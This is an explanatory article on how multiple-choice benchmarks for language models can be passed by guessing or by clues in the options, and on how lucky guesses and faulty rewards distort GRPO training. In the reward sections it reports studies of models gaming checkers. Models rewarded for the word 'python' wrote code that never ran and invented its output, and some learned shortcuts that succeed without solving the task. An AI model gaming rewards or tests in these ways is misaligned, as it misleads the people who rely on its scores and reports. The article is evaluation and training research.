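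The group score awards a point only if a model answers both questions correctly for both pictures. With two possible answers to each question, four independent blind guesses are all right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. A weaker rule awards a point for answering one question correctly for both pictures, which blind guessing achieves 25% of the time.

The design also blocks clues that rotation leaves in place. The designers trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of each of several popular image tests, without the images, and it scored well above chance on the other half. When they did the same with NaturalBench, it stayed at chance. But finding suitable pairs takes work. The designers searched for pictures that other models confused, had ChatGPT write the questions, and employed people to check every answer.

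Group scores can make a model look much worse than its individual answers do:

| | Single answers right | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 50% | 6.25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Humans | 97.5% | 92.1% |

If o3's errors were independent, its 86.1% accuracy on single answers would give a group score of 55%, almost exactly what it got. GPT-4o's group score is below the 44% that independent errors would give, probably because it tends to give the same answer for both pictures. When it does, one of the two answers is wrong, and one wrong answer fails the group.

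*Winoground*, a test from 2022, also uses groups of four. Each group has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four scores. To pass, it must score the right caption higher for each picture and the right picture higher for each caption.

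This makes four comparisons, but they share the same four scores, so the chance level is 1/6 rather than the 1/16 that four independent comparisons would give. All four succeed only if the two right combinations have the two highest scores, and with random scores each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that this rule is too strict. Suppose the right combinations score 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.5. The model fails because 0.6 is lower than 0.8. But if each caption is known to belong to exactly one picture, the model only has to compare the two ways of pairing them all up. The right pairing totals 1.5 and the wrong one 1.3, so the model chooses correctly, which Zhu and colleagues count as a success.

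Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the score of SigLIP-B16, a model that rates how well captions fit pictures, rises from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%. They present the GPT-4.1 result as the first to surpass the estimated human score of 85.5%. They can also turn these successes into successes under the old rule, without an answer key, by training the model on the pairings it has chosen until it scores them highest.

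But there are only two possible pairings, so the chance level under the new rule is 1/2, and the extra training would also raise a blind guesser's score from 1/6 to 1/2. Corrected for guessing, SigLIP-B16 still improves a lot, from −8% to 34%, and GPT-4.1 rises from 64% to 83%. The human score, which comes from the old rule, also becomes 83%, so GPT-4.1 no longer leads.

The second part of the method is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't change the scoring rule. The model trains repeatedly on the pairings it is most confident about, again without the answer key, which raises SigLIP-B16's score from 67% to 72.5%. Zhu and colleagues also pooled all the pictures and captions and had the model match them all at once. SigLIP-B16 scored 44%, far above what random matching would score. However, a model that always found the right group and then guessed between its two captions would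 score 50%.

*NaturalBench* reports a similar jump. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6% when it was forced to give one answer to two of the four combinations of picture and question and the other answer to the remaining two. This rule raises the chance level from 6.25% to 16.7% (1/6), which accounts for only a small part of the increase. *NaturalBench* notes that the rule departs from the original task, where a model answers about one picture at a time.

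### Select all that apply

A question can also have several right options, all of which the test-taker must find. With k options there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to select at least one, so five options allow 31 answers, and a blind guess among them succeeds 3.2% of the time. Any hint about the number of right options makes guessing easier. If the test-taker knows that exactly two of the five are right, only ten answers remain, and a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. Partial credit also makes guessing easier, because marking each option separately in effect turns the question into five true/false questions.

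Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, tested 27 models on 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions, each with 3 to 16 options and at least two right ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right set on 41.8% of the questions, although 87.5% of the options it picked were right. Most models selected too few options. The researchers suggest this is because models train mostly on questions with a single right answer.

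Telling three of the models how many options were right raised their average score from 33% to 54%. Easier guessing can't explain most of that rise. On a six-option question with two right answers, for example, the hint reduces the possible answers from 57 to 15, which raises the chance level from about 2% to 7%. An exact-match score therefore depends partly on how well a model judges how many options to select, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge of the subject.

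### Why three options are often enough for people

Researchers who study human exams have often recommended fewer options. In *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*, Rodriguez (2005) combined 80 years of research. Rodriguez found that, on average, going from five or four options to three made little or no difference to how hard the questions were, how well they separated strong students from weak ones, or how reliable the scores were. Students also get through more three-option questions in the same time, so the exam can cover more of the subject.

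Many distractors tempt almost nobody, so dropping one can reduce a test's precision less than it would if all were equally tempting. In that case, a three-option test would need 20% more questions than a four-option test to be as precise for a student who knows half the answers. Researchers often call a distractor functioning if at least 5% of test-takers choose it. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (2009) found that only about half of the distractors in tests written by teaching staff met the researchers' standard, and only 13.8% of the questions had three that did. Professional test-writers have the same difficulty. *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (Haladyna and Downing, 1993) examined three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options.

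*Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* (2023) compared five options with three in an exam for medical students. Of the 200 wrong options in the five-option version, 111 attracted fewer than 5% of the students, and 73 attracted none. The three-option questions separated strong and weak students slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

In *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* (2023), cutting the options from four to three made one medical exam about two points easier and did not measurably change the difficulty of another. If students had known half the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, scores would have risen by about four points. Presumably many of them had already ruled out the option the examiners removed.

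Findings differ. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* (2023) cites a study in which four-option questions were more reliable than three-option ones, and warns that having only two or three options makes guessing easier.

The case for three options is weaker for language models. Reading time hardly matters for them, and a small expert test such as GPQA Diamond is limited more by the supply of good questions than by time. A weak model may also choose options that students rule out at once. The smaller GPT-3 models, for instance, scored near chance on MMLU, as if they could not rule out any options. As models improve, they will rule out more distractors, so the extra options will do less to prevent lucky guesses. Test designers can check this by counting how often models choose each distractor, instead of relying on data from students. Distractor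 quality also matters in training, where Guo and colleagues found that it had more effect than the number of distractors.

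## Can a model find the right option without knowing the answer?

The chance level of 1/k applies to guesses that ignore what the options say. A test-taker who reads the options can often do better without knowing the answer, because right options tend to differ from wrong ones in ways unrelated to the question.

Chandak and colleagues point to two MMLU-Pro questions where a model could spot the right answer without knowing any biology or chemistry. The first is about which cell components bacteria lack. Nine of its options list three components each, and the right one lists six. The second is about a change in entropy. Nine of its options give a number followed by the unit J/K, while the right one is just 0, with no unit.

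Other ways to find the right option take some skill, though less than the examiner intended. Someone who can't solve the equation x³ − 2x = 21 can still try the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 and find that 3 works. Someone who half remembers a subject can eliminate the options that look absurd. All of these methods beat chance, and correcting for guessing doesn't remove the extra points.

### What the options alone give away

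Choice-only accuracy is how often a model picks the right option when it sees the options but not the question. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on sets of options with the right one marked. If a test had no training questions of its own, they trained on a random half of it and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Test | Options | Chance level | Choice-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
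|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag, common sense | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last two tests are revisions meant to remove such clues. Turner and Kurzeja had shown that looking for the odd one out scored well on the original TruthfulQA, so the new version has only one wrong option per question. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, an older test. Models that simply receive the options in a prompt do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

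Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. Choice-only accuracy was 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model, compared with 39% on MMLU itself.

All of these figures are lower bounds on how much the options reveal about the answer, since another classifier might find clues that this one missed. Even DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters, did about as well on MMLU and TruthfulQA v2, though it learned nothing from the ten-option tests.

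### Trained classifiers and prompted models

By this measure, the corrected score is higher on MMLU-Pro (34%) than on MMLU (19%). Raman and colleagues found the opposite when they gave 27 models the options in a prompt, without any extra training, and corrected the scores for guessing in the same way. Only two of the models, both from Mistral, did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Most of the models that don't reason at length before answering had corrected scores of 5% to 10% on MMLU-Pro.

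The two results are compatible, because fine-tuning can teach a model to use clues that it wouldn't otherwise use. A fine-tuned classifier sees many option sets with the right answer marked, so it can learn the habits of the test's writers. A prompted model has no marked examples and must rely on clues it already recognises, such as a plainly false option. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the options from MMLU-Pro, without fine-tuning, it scored 23%, or 14% after correction, compared with 34% after fine-tuning.

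GPT-4-Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra distractors, and they probably contain clues that a model can learn. A classifier that recognised all of them by their style would often be left with the original four options. The fine-tuned model scores 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and a similar 41% on MMLU-Pro. This is speculative, but it would explain why extra distractors can make a test harder for a prompted model and easier for a trained one.

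The prompted result is more relevant to how far an ordinary test score reflects guesswork. A model that trains on multiple-choice questions is more like the classifier, because it learns from its rewards which options were right.

### Deleting the questions that give too much away

One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from the official exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given each set of options eight times, in random orders and without the question. It chose the right option 38% of the time overall, and all eight times on 1,419 questions. Blind guessing would be expected to get all eight right on fewer than one question.

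Ovcharov deleted the questions that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on those, below the chance level of 25%, because the filter had removed many questions on which the option it picked most often was right. But GPT-5.6, a stronger model that was not used for the filtering, picked the right option 51.5% of the time without being shown the question.

Ovcharov also checked how much of each model's score came from a preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above chance, but it chose A for 92% of the questions, and A was right for 29% of them. After subtracting the score expected from letter preference alone, Llama had less than one point left, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 8, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 24 and GPT-5.6 had 26.5.

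A second check placed the right option first, second, third and fourth in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the right option in a given position equals how often it picks that position, so its four accuracies must add up to 100%, whichever positions it prefers. For Sonnet 4.6 they added up to 143%, although the model scored only 12% when the right option came first and 65% when it came last. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 201%.

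The exam had been public since 2024, so the stronger models might have memorised it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the models for its exact wording, which can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close 8.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the questions. But they answered those questions no more accurately than the others, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the excess.

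Rewriting the distractors pushed choice-only accuracy down to 16.8%, far enough below chance to show that the options still gave clues to the answer. The format of the options made more difference. On LEXam, another law test, models scored at chance when they weren't shown the question. Its options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the stem, so they mean nothing on their own.

### The effective number of options

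A model that sees the question but lacks the evidence needed to answer it can also narrow down the options. In *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023) trained a model to answer reading-comprehension questions without seeing the passage. On RACE++, a set of four-option English exam questions for Chinese high-school students, it scored 57%, compared with 85% for a model that saw the passage. One question asked for the name of a girl's sister, and some of the options were boys' names, which could be ruled out without the passage.

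Liusie and colleagues measured how far each question had narrowed. The model assigns a probability pᵢ to each option, and the entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The effective number of options is N = 2ᴴ. If the model gives all four options equal probability, H is 2 and N is 4. If it gives two options zero probability and the other two equal probability, H is 1 and N is 2. If it gives one option all the probability, H is 0 and N is 1.

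If the model's probabilities are accurate, its chance of success is at least 1/N, where N is the effective number of options, but it can be much higher. Suppose one option has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. N is then 2.56 and 1/N is 39%, but choosing the most likely option succeeds 70% of the time. N measures how uncertain the model is, so a test designer who wants the success rate needs the highest probability instead.

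The measure also identifies questions that people can answer without reading the passage. Three graduate students who weren't given the passages answered the 100 questions with the lowest effective number of options and the 100 with the highest. They got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second. A test designer could use the measure to find individual questions with weak distractors, which an average score for the whole test wouldn't show.

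Tests about videos have the same weakness. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on six such tests, both with the videos and with only the questions and options. On EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, it scored 48% without the video and 81% with it. On Perception Test, where chance is about 32%, it scored 38% without the video and 83% with it. Across the six tests, the model kept 29% of its lead over chance when it couldn't see the video.

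### How much models gain from seeing the options

Raman and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the same questions, using 15 tests and models ranging from one with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3.

| What the model sees | What can raise its score |
|---|---|
| Options only | Clues in the options |
| Question and options together | Knowledge, clues, elimination, working backwards and luck |
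| Question only, with a free-text answer | Knowledge, and rarely luck |
| Question first, then the options after it has reasoned | Knowledge, and some help when it chooses |
| Options with "none of the above" in place of one of them | The same as before, but elimination is riskier |

Their measure of exploitation is, as before, the real score with options minus the score that the solve-or-guess model predicts from free text. If A is the accuracy with options and F the accuracy in free text, then

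E = A − [F + (1 − F)/k].

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. Blind guessing explains only part of this gap, because a model that gets half the questions right in free text would gain only 12.5 points by guessing among four options on the rest. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

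When a model is right with options and wrong without them, one harmless explanation is that it made a small calculation error and then picked the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of such cases for a reasoning model. The share was much higher for some other models, and above 80% for the two smaller versions of Gemma 3.

The measure has a ceiling that makes strong models hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions correctly in free text. The solve-or-guess model predicts a score of 83% with four options, so even a perfect score would put o3's exploitation at only 17 points. A low value for such a model doesn't mean that it ignores the options.

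The measure also depends on how strictly someone grades the free-text answers, because every right answer that the grader rejects counts as exploitation. Piercy and colleagues' results on EgoSchema show how much this can matter. Gemini scored 81% with options, but two automatic judges accepted only 23% and 30% of its free-text answers. When another model matched each of those answers to the most similar option, 74% of them led to the right one. Some of these matches may have been lucky, but most of the free-text answers evidently contained enough to single out the right option, even if they were too vague or too different in wording for the judges. (Whether automatic grading can be made reliable is a separate question.)

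Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Piercy and colleagues got less encouraging results with AI agents that search a video step by step. Revealing the options only after the search, rather than from the start, changed the score by at most 3.4 points in all 18 combinations of agent and test, so most of the advantage of having options came from choosing among them at the end.

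In the final step, Raman and colleagues' non-reasoning models had to name a letter immediately, while the video agents could see the record of their whole search. Video questions also tend to allow the same event to be described in many ways, so the agent may learn from the options what kind of answer is expected.

### "None of the above"

Elimination and working backwards both depend on the right answer being among the options. Raman and colleagues removed that guarantee by replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct. In questions with k options, the statement replaced the right answer 1/k of the time and a wrong one otherwise, so it was correct exactly as often as a blind guess would be.

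When the models weren't shown the question, the change cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the missing question as a trick.

When the models reasoned about the question before seeing the altered options, most scored 2 to 15 points below their usual multiple-choice accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" on 58% of the questions where that option was correct and on only 6% of those where it was incorrect, so it was not choosing the option indiscriminately. On the other 42% of questions where "none of the above" was correct, it picked a wrong answer, which a model that had solved the question would be unlikely to do.

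Without such an option, many models choose a wrong answer even when they can solve the problem. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply with A or B. GPT-4o never objected, although it got every sum right when one of the options was correct. Even when warned that the answer might be missing, it objected only 0.9% of the time. Letting models reason first helped a lot, so part of the problem was the instruction to reply with a single letter.

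Adding "none of the above" weakens elimination but doesn't stop it, since a model can still rule out the other options one by one. Harder distractors don't reliably solve the problem either. In tests by Raman and colleagues, reasoning models benefited more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models did from MMLU's. They also warn against using wrong choices to diagnose errors, because the option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made.

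### When is success without the question a flaw?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model can achieve high choice-only accuracy by using knowledge and inference, much as a student with partial knowledge makes an informed guess. They therefore disagree with the many researchers who treat such accuracy as proof that a test is faulty.

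They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a test of school science. All the models beat chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC this way. Reasoning before answering improved choice-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, but it helped in most of them when the model saw the question. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, every reasoning model had higher choice-only accuracy than every non-reasoning model. All the models in those experiments wrote out their reasoning, so the difference probably came from how developers had trained them.

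Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC to find out how the models succeeded. Sometimes the models relied on shallow cues, and one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or tried to work out the missing question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question was about renewable resources and chose trees.

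When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where it chose the right option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. On ARC, shallow cues were more common in the failures than in the successes.

This is good evidence that models can infer the question, but it doesn't show that the inference led to the answer. A model could choose the right option for a shallow reason and then think of a question to fit it. The models could also be relying on memory, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word. Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its choice. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by adding oddities to 42 questions, such as two identical options, and found that the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer.

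*BenchMarker* (2026) uses the distinction to test individual questions. Several models see only the options, choose an answer and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the original. If the models choose the right option but guess a different question, *BenchMarker* counts the original question as flawed. In one example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling.

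The rule seems too strict for some questions. If one option states a true fact and the other three are false, a model can choose correctly without seeing the question. For example, one question on the Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the Civil Code. A distractor changes "minor" to "various", which differs by only two letters in Ukrainian. A model that recognises the genuine phrase has learned something about the law, even if it can't see the question.

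Whether that counts as a flaw depends on what the test is for. A reading or video test fails whenever a model can get the answer without the passage or video, even by clever inference. On a test of factual knowledge, recognising the true statement is part of what the examiner wants to measure. Neither kind of success shows that the model could have produced the answer without being given options, which people seldom supply when they ask a chatbot a question.

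### Do models use the clues when they can see the question?

A model that can answer from the options alone may still work through the problem when it sees the whole question. If it scores 80% with the question and 40% without, it could also be able to solve all of that 40% by working through the problem. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their figures as a measure of how many questions a model could answer from the options alone.

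Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that models do not rely only on clues in the options. On ARC and MMLU, models were far more accurate with the question than without it. In the reasoning they wrote with the question in view, shallow remarks usually came after the model had found an answer, as a check. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model both by fine-tuning it on the right answers and by using GRPO to reward reasoning that led to them. GRPO improved the model's accuracy on full questions more than its accuracy when it saw only the options.

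SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, is a more worrying case. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning first, they scored only slightly higher with the question than without it, so most of their correct answers could have come from the options alone. The difference between the two scores grew noticeably when the models reasoned first. Models may rely on clues in the options when a question is too hard for them.

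A more direct test would change a clue but keep the question the same. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question about how best to demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle. A model that uses the chemistry to answer should choose the stove as readily as the engine, so making such changes across a whole test, with the questions visible, would show how many right answers depend on the clues.

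## What does a lucky guess teach a model that is trained on its answers?

A lucky guess on a test changes only the score, but in training by reward it also changes the model, because the update makes the reasoning that came before the right answer more probable. If that reasoning was flawed, the reward is spurious. The harm depends on how common spurious rewards are, and even more on whether the same flawed reasoning is rewarded repeatedly.

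### How many rewards are lucky

If the solve-or-guess model holds for repeated attempts at one question, a share p of the attempts earns a reward by solving it and a share (1 − p)/k earns one by luck. The lucky share of the rewards is therefore

((1 − p)/k) / (p + (1 − p)/k).

With four options and p = 10%, for example, a model that makes 100 attempts gets on average 10 rewards by solving the question and 22.5 by guessing, so 69% of its rewards come from lucky guesses.

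| Format | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 98% | 82% | 33% | 11% |
| Four options | 96% | 69% | 20% | 6% |
| Ten options | 91% | 47% | 9% | 2% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Half of the rewards are lucky when p equals 1/(k + 1), which is 20% for four options and 9% for ten. The share of lucky rewards falls as the model improves. But the model learns nothing more from a question it solves every time, so it has the most to learn from hard questions, where most rewards are lucky.

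### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

If a model attempts a question eight times, GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by taking its reward, 1 or 0, subtracting the average of the eight rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation. Training then makes the attempt's text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

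If one of the eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure −1. In general, when a share m of the attempts succeeds, each success gets √((1 − m)/m), so a lone success gets the largest push. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives it 2.47.)

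If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The answer format therefore matters for questions the model can't solve. With an open-ended answer, it almost always gets eight zeros and no update. With four options, eight blind guesses include at least one success 90% of the time, and nearly all of those groups also contain a failure. The update then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before the lucky guess.

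Adding options makes lucky guesses rarer, but it also makes a lucky guess more likely to be the only correct answer in its group, and GRPO gives the largest advantage to a lone correct answer. Going from four options to ten cuts the expected number of lucky rewards in a group of eight from 2 to 0.8, a fall of 60%, but the sum of the positive advantages falls by only 45%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives a lone correct answer an advantage of 0.875 and a correct answer in a half-correct group 0.5, a smaller difference than under GRPO.

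### Noise and bias

If a model guesses blindly among k options, all flawed reasoning is equally likely to be rewarded. Training strengthens a piece of flawed reasoning after a lucky guess and weakens it after an unlucky one, so these changes tend to cancel over many questions. Sound reasoning is rewarded every time and flawed reasoning 1/k of the time, so training still favours sound reasoning on average. But lucky guesses reduce the difference in expected reward from 1 to 1 − 1/k and add noise that makes each update less reliable.

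If a shortcut succeeds more often than blind guessing, training biases the model toward it. Suppose a model can't solve a set of ten-option questions and makes eight attempts at each. In four it guesses blindly, and in the other four it picks the option that looks different from the rest, which is correct 40% of the time. (The classifier that saw only the options of MMLU-Pro did about as well.) On average, the blind guesses produce 0.4 rewards and the shortcut produces 1.6. Because the shortcut produces 80% of the rewards, the model learns to use it more often, and further training on similar questions strengthens the habit.

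Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference by corrupting rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. When they gave wrong rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but usually ended up about as good. When they also rewarded every answer that contained a certain word, the result depended on the word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% when the rewarded word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python", according to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

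Models rewarded for writing "Certainly" mostly kept reasoning correctly after the word, but nearly every answer earned a reward, so the reward gave little incentive to improve. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model produced the rewarded pattern at the start, and on whether answers with that pattern were better or worse than average. Patterns that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common at the start, and tended to die out if they were rare.

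The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the final model would be. In one experiment, the checker also accepted answers within a margin of the right one, and learning stalled. Accepting wrong answers only above the right one, or only below it, halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward but made the final model worse, probably because the model learned to miss in that direction.

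These triggers worked every time, but a shortcut on multiple-choice questions works only some of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Unreliable shortcuts may therefore be harder to learn when the model can also solve the task. When it can't, it has no sound reasoning to use instead, and even a shortcut that works 40% of the time beats blind guessing.

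### A theory of noisy rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors in the reward affect GRPO. A false positive is a reward for a bad attempt, and a false negative is a missing reward for a good one. Their index J is 1 minus the rates of both errors, so a perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. If p is the share of good attempts, their equation for its growth is

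dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall and only drifts at random. If J is negative, bad attempts earn more than good ones and p falls towards 0. Errors that leave J above zero should therefore slow training without changing where it ends.

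They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using groups of eight attempts and adding errors to the rewards. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
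| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of the change matches the theory in every row. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

Lucky guesses are false positives, and in the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than the same rate of false negatives. The equation can explain this through σ. For a question that the model solves 13% of the time, rewards vary much more with 70% false positives than with 70% false negatives, so the equation gives less than half the learning speed with false positives.

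### What the theory implies for blind guessing

If sound reasoning always leads to the right option and flawed reasoning leads to it 1/k of the time, the false-positive rate is 1/k, the false-negative rate is 0, and J = 1 − 1/k. J is then 0.5 for true/false questions, 0.75 for four options and 0.9 for ten. Because it is positive in every format, the theory predicts that a model can learn from any of them, given enough training.

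Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. For blind guessing, however, σ also depends on k and p. Putting both into the equation gives a speed, relative to a format without lucky guesses, of

√((1 − 1/k) × the share of rewards that are not lucky).

| Format | J | Relative speed at p = 10% | Relative speed at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 0.5 | 30% | 58% |
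| Four options | 0.75 | 48% | 77% |
| Ten options | 0.9 | 69% | 90% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.999 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Guessing therefore slows training most at the start, when the model solves few questions. At p = 1%, a four-option question would train the model at only 17% of the full speed.

These figures rest on assumptions that often fail in real training, such as every flawed attempt having the same 1/k chance of success. If a model can discard two of four options, its flawed attempts succeed half the time, and J falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If it learns a shortcut, its errors are no longer random and J loses much of its meaning. Egashira and colleagues found that neither J nor the overall error rate predicted the effects of systematic errors.

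The theory also treats each question separately. In its equation, p can't grow from zero, so lucky rewards can't teach the model to solve a question it never solves. But the same model answers every question, so an update after a lucky guess on one can change its answers to others.

Another assumption is that the attempts in a group are independent. Models often repeat the same guess, and if all eight attempts choose the same option, they all succeed or all fail, and the group produces no update. The estimate that 90% of groups contain a lucky reward is therefore probably too high for a model with strong preferences among the options.

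Finally, many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles below 1, at a level that depends on J, so noisy rewards can lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning. Experiments give mixed results even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

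### Discounting rewards that are probably lucky

A trainer can't tell whether a single right answer was lucky, but the success rate over several attempts gives a clue. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable if the model's true success rate on it is above 1/k. They start by treating all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the probability that the question is solvable is

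∫ Beta(μ; 1 + c, 1 + n − c) dμ, from μ = 1/k to μ = 1,

where μ is the true success rate and Beta is the standard probability distribution for an unknown rate. One success in eight attempts gives a probability of 30% with four options and 77% with ten, because a lucky guess is a less likely explanation when there are more options. One success in 32 attempts at a four-option question gives only 0.1%.

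They multiply each advantage from Dr. GRPO by this probability. The table shows the effect on a successful attempt in a group of eight attempts at a question with four options.

| Successes in the group | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Probability of solvable | Discounted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 30% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 83% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.48 |
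| 6 | 0.58 | 0.25 | almost 100% | 0.25 |

Questions that the model gets right three or four times out of eight now count most in training, and a lone correct answer no longer produces the largest update.

Schumann and Riezler sampled 32 attempts at each question, grouped the questions by the number of right answers, and further trained Llama2 7B separately on 2,000 right answers from each group. On three datasets, accuracy improved most when the answers came from questions that the model got right some of the time, rather than rarely or nearly always.

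They then used the discount in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama3 1B on AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics questions, and also tested it on multiple-choice versions of two other sets. Another language model judged whether the reasoning behind each right answer was sound. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Dr. GRPO | With the discount |
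|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Right answers | 41.9% | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| AQuA | Sound reasoning among right answers | 47.0% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| MATH | Right answers | 45.1% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| MATH | Sound reasoning among right answers | 45.7% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K | Right answers | 55.6% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| GSM8K | Sound reasoning among right answers | 66.0% | 71.2% | 73.5% |

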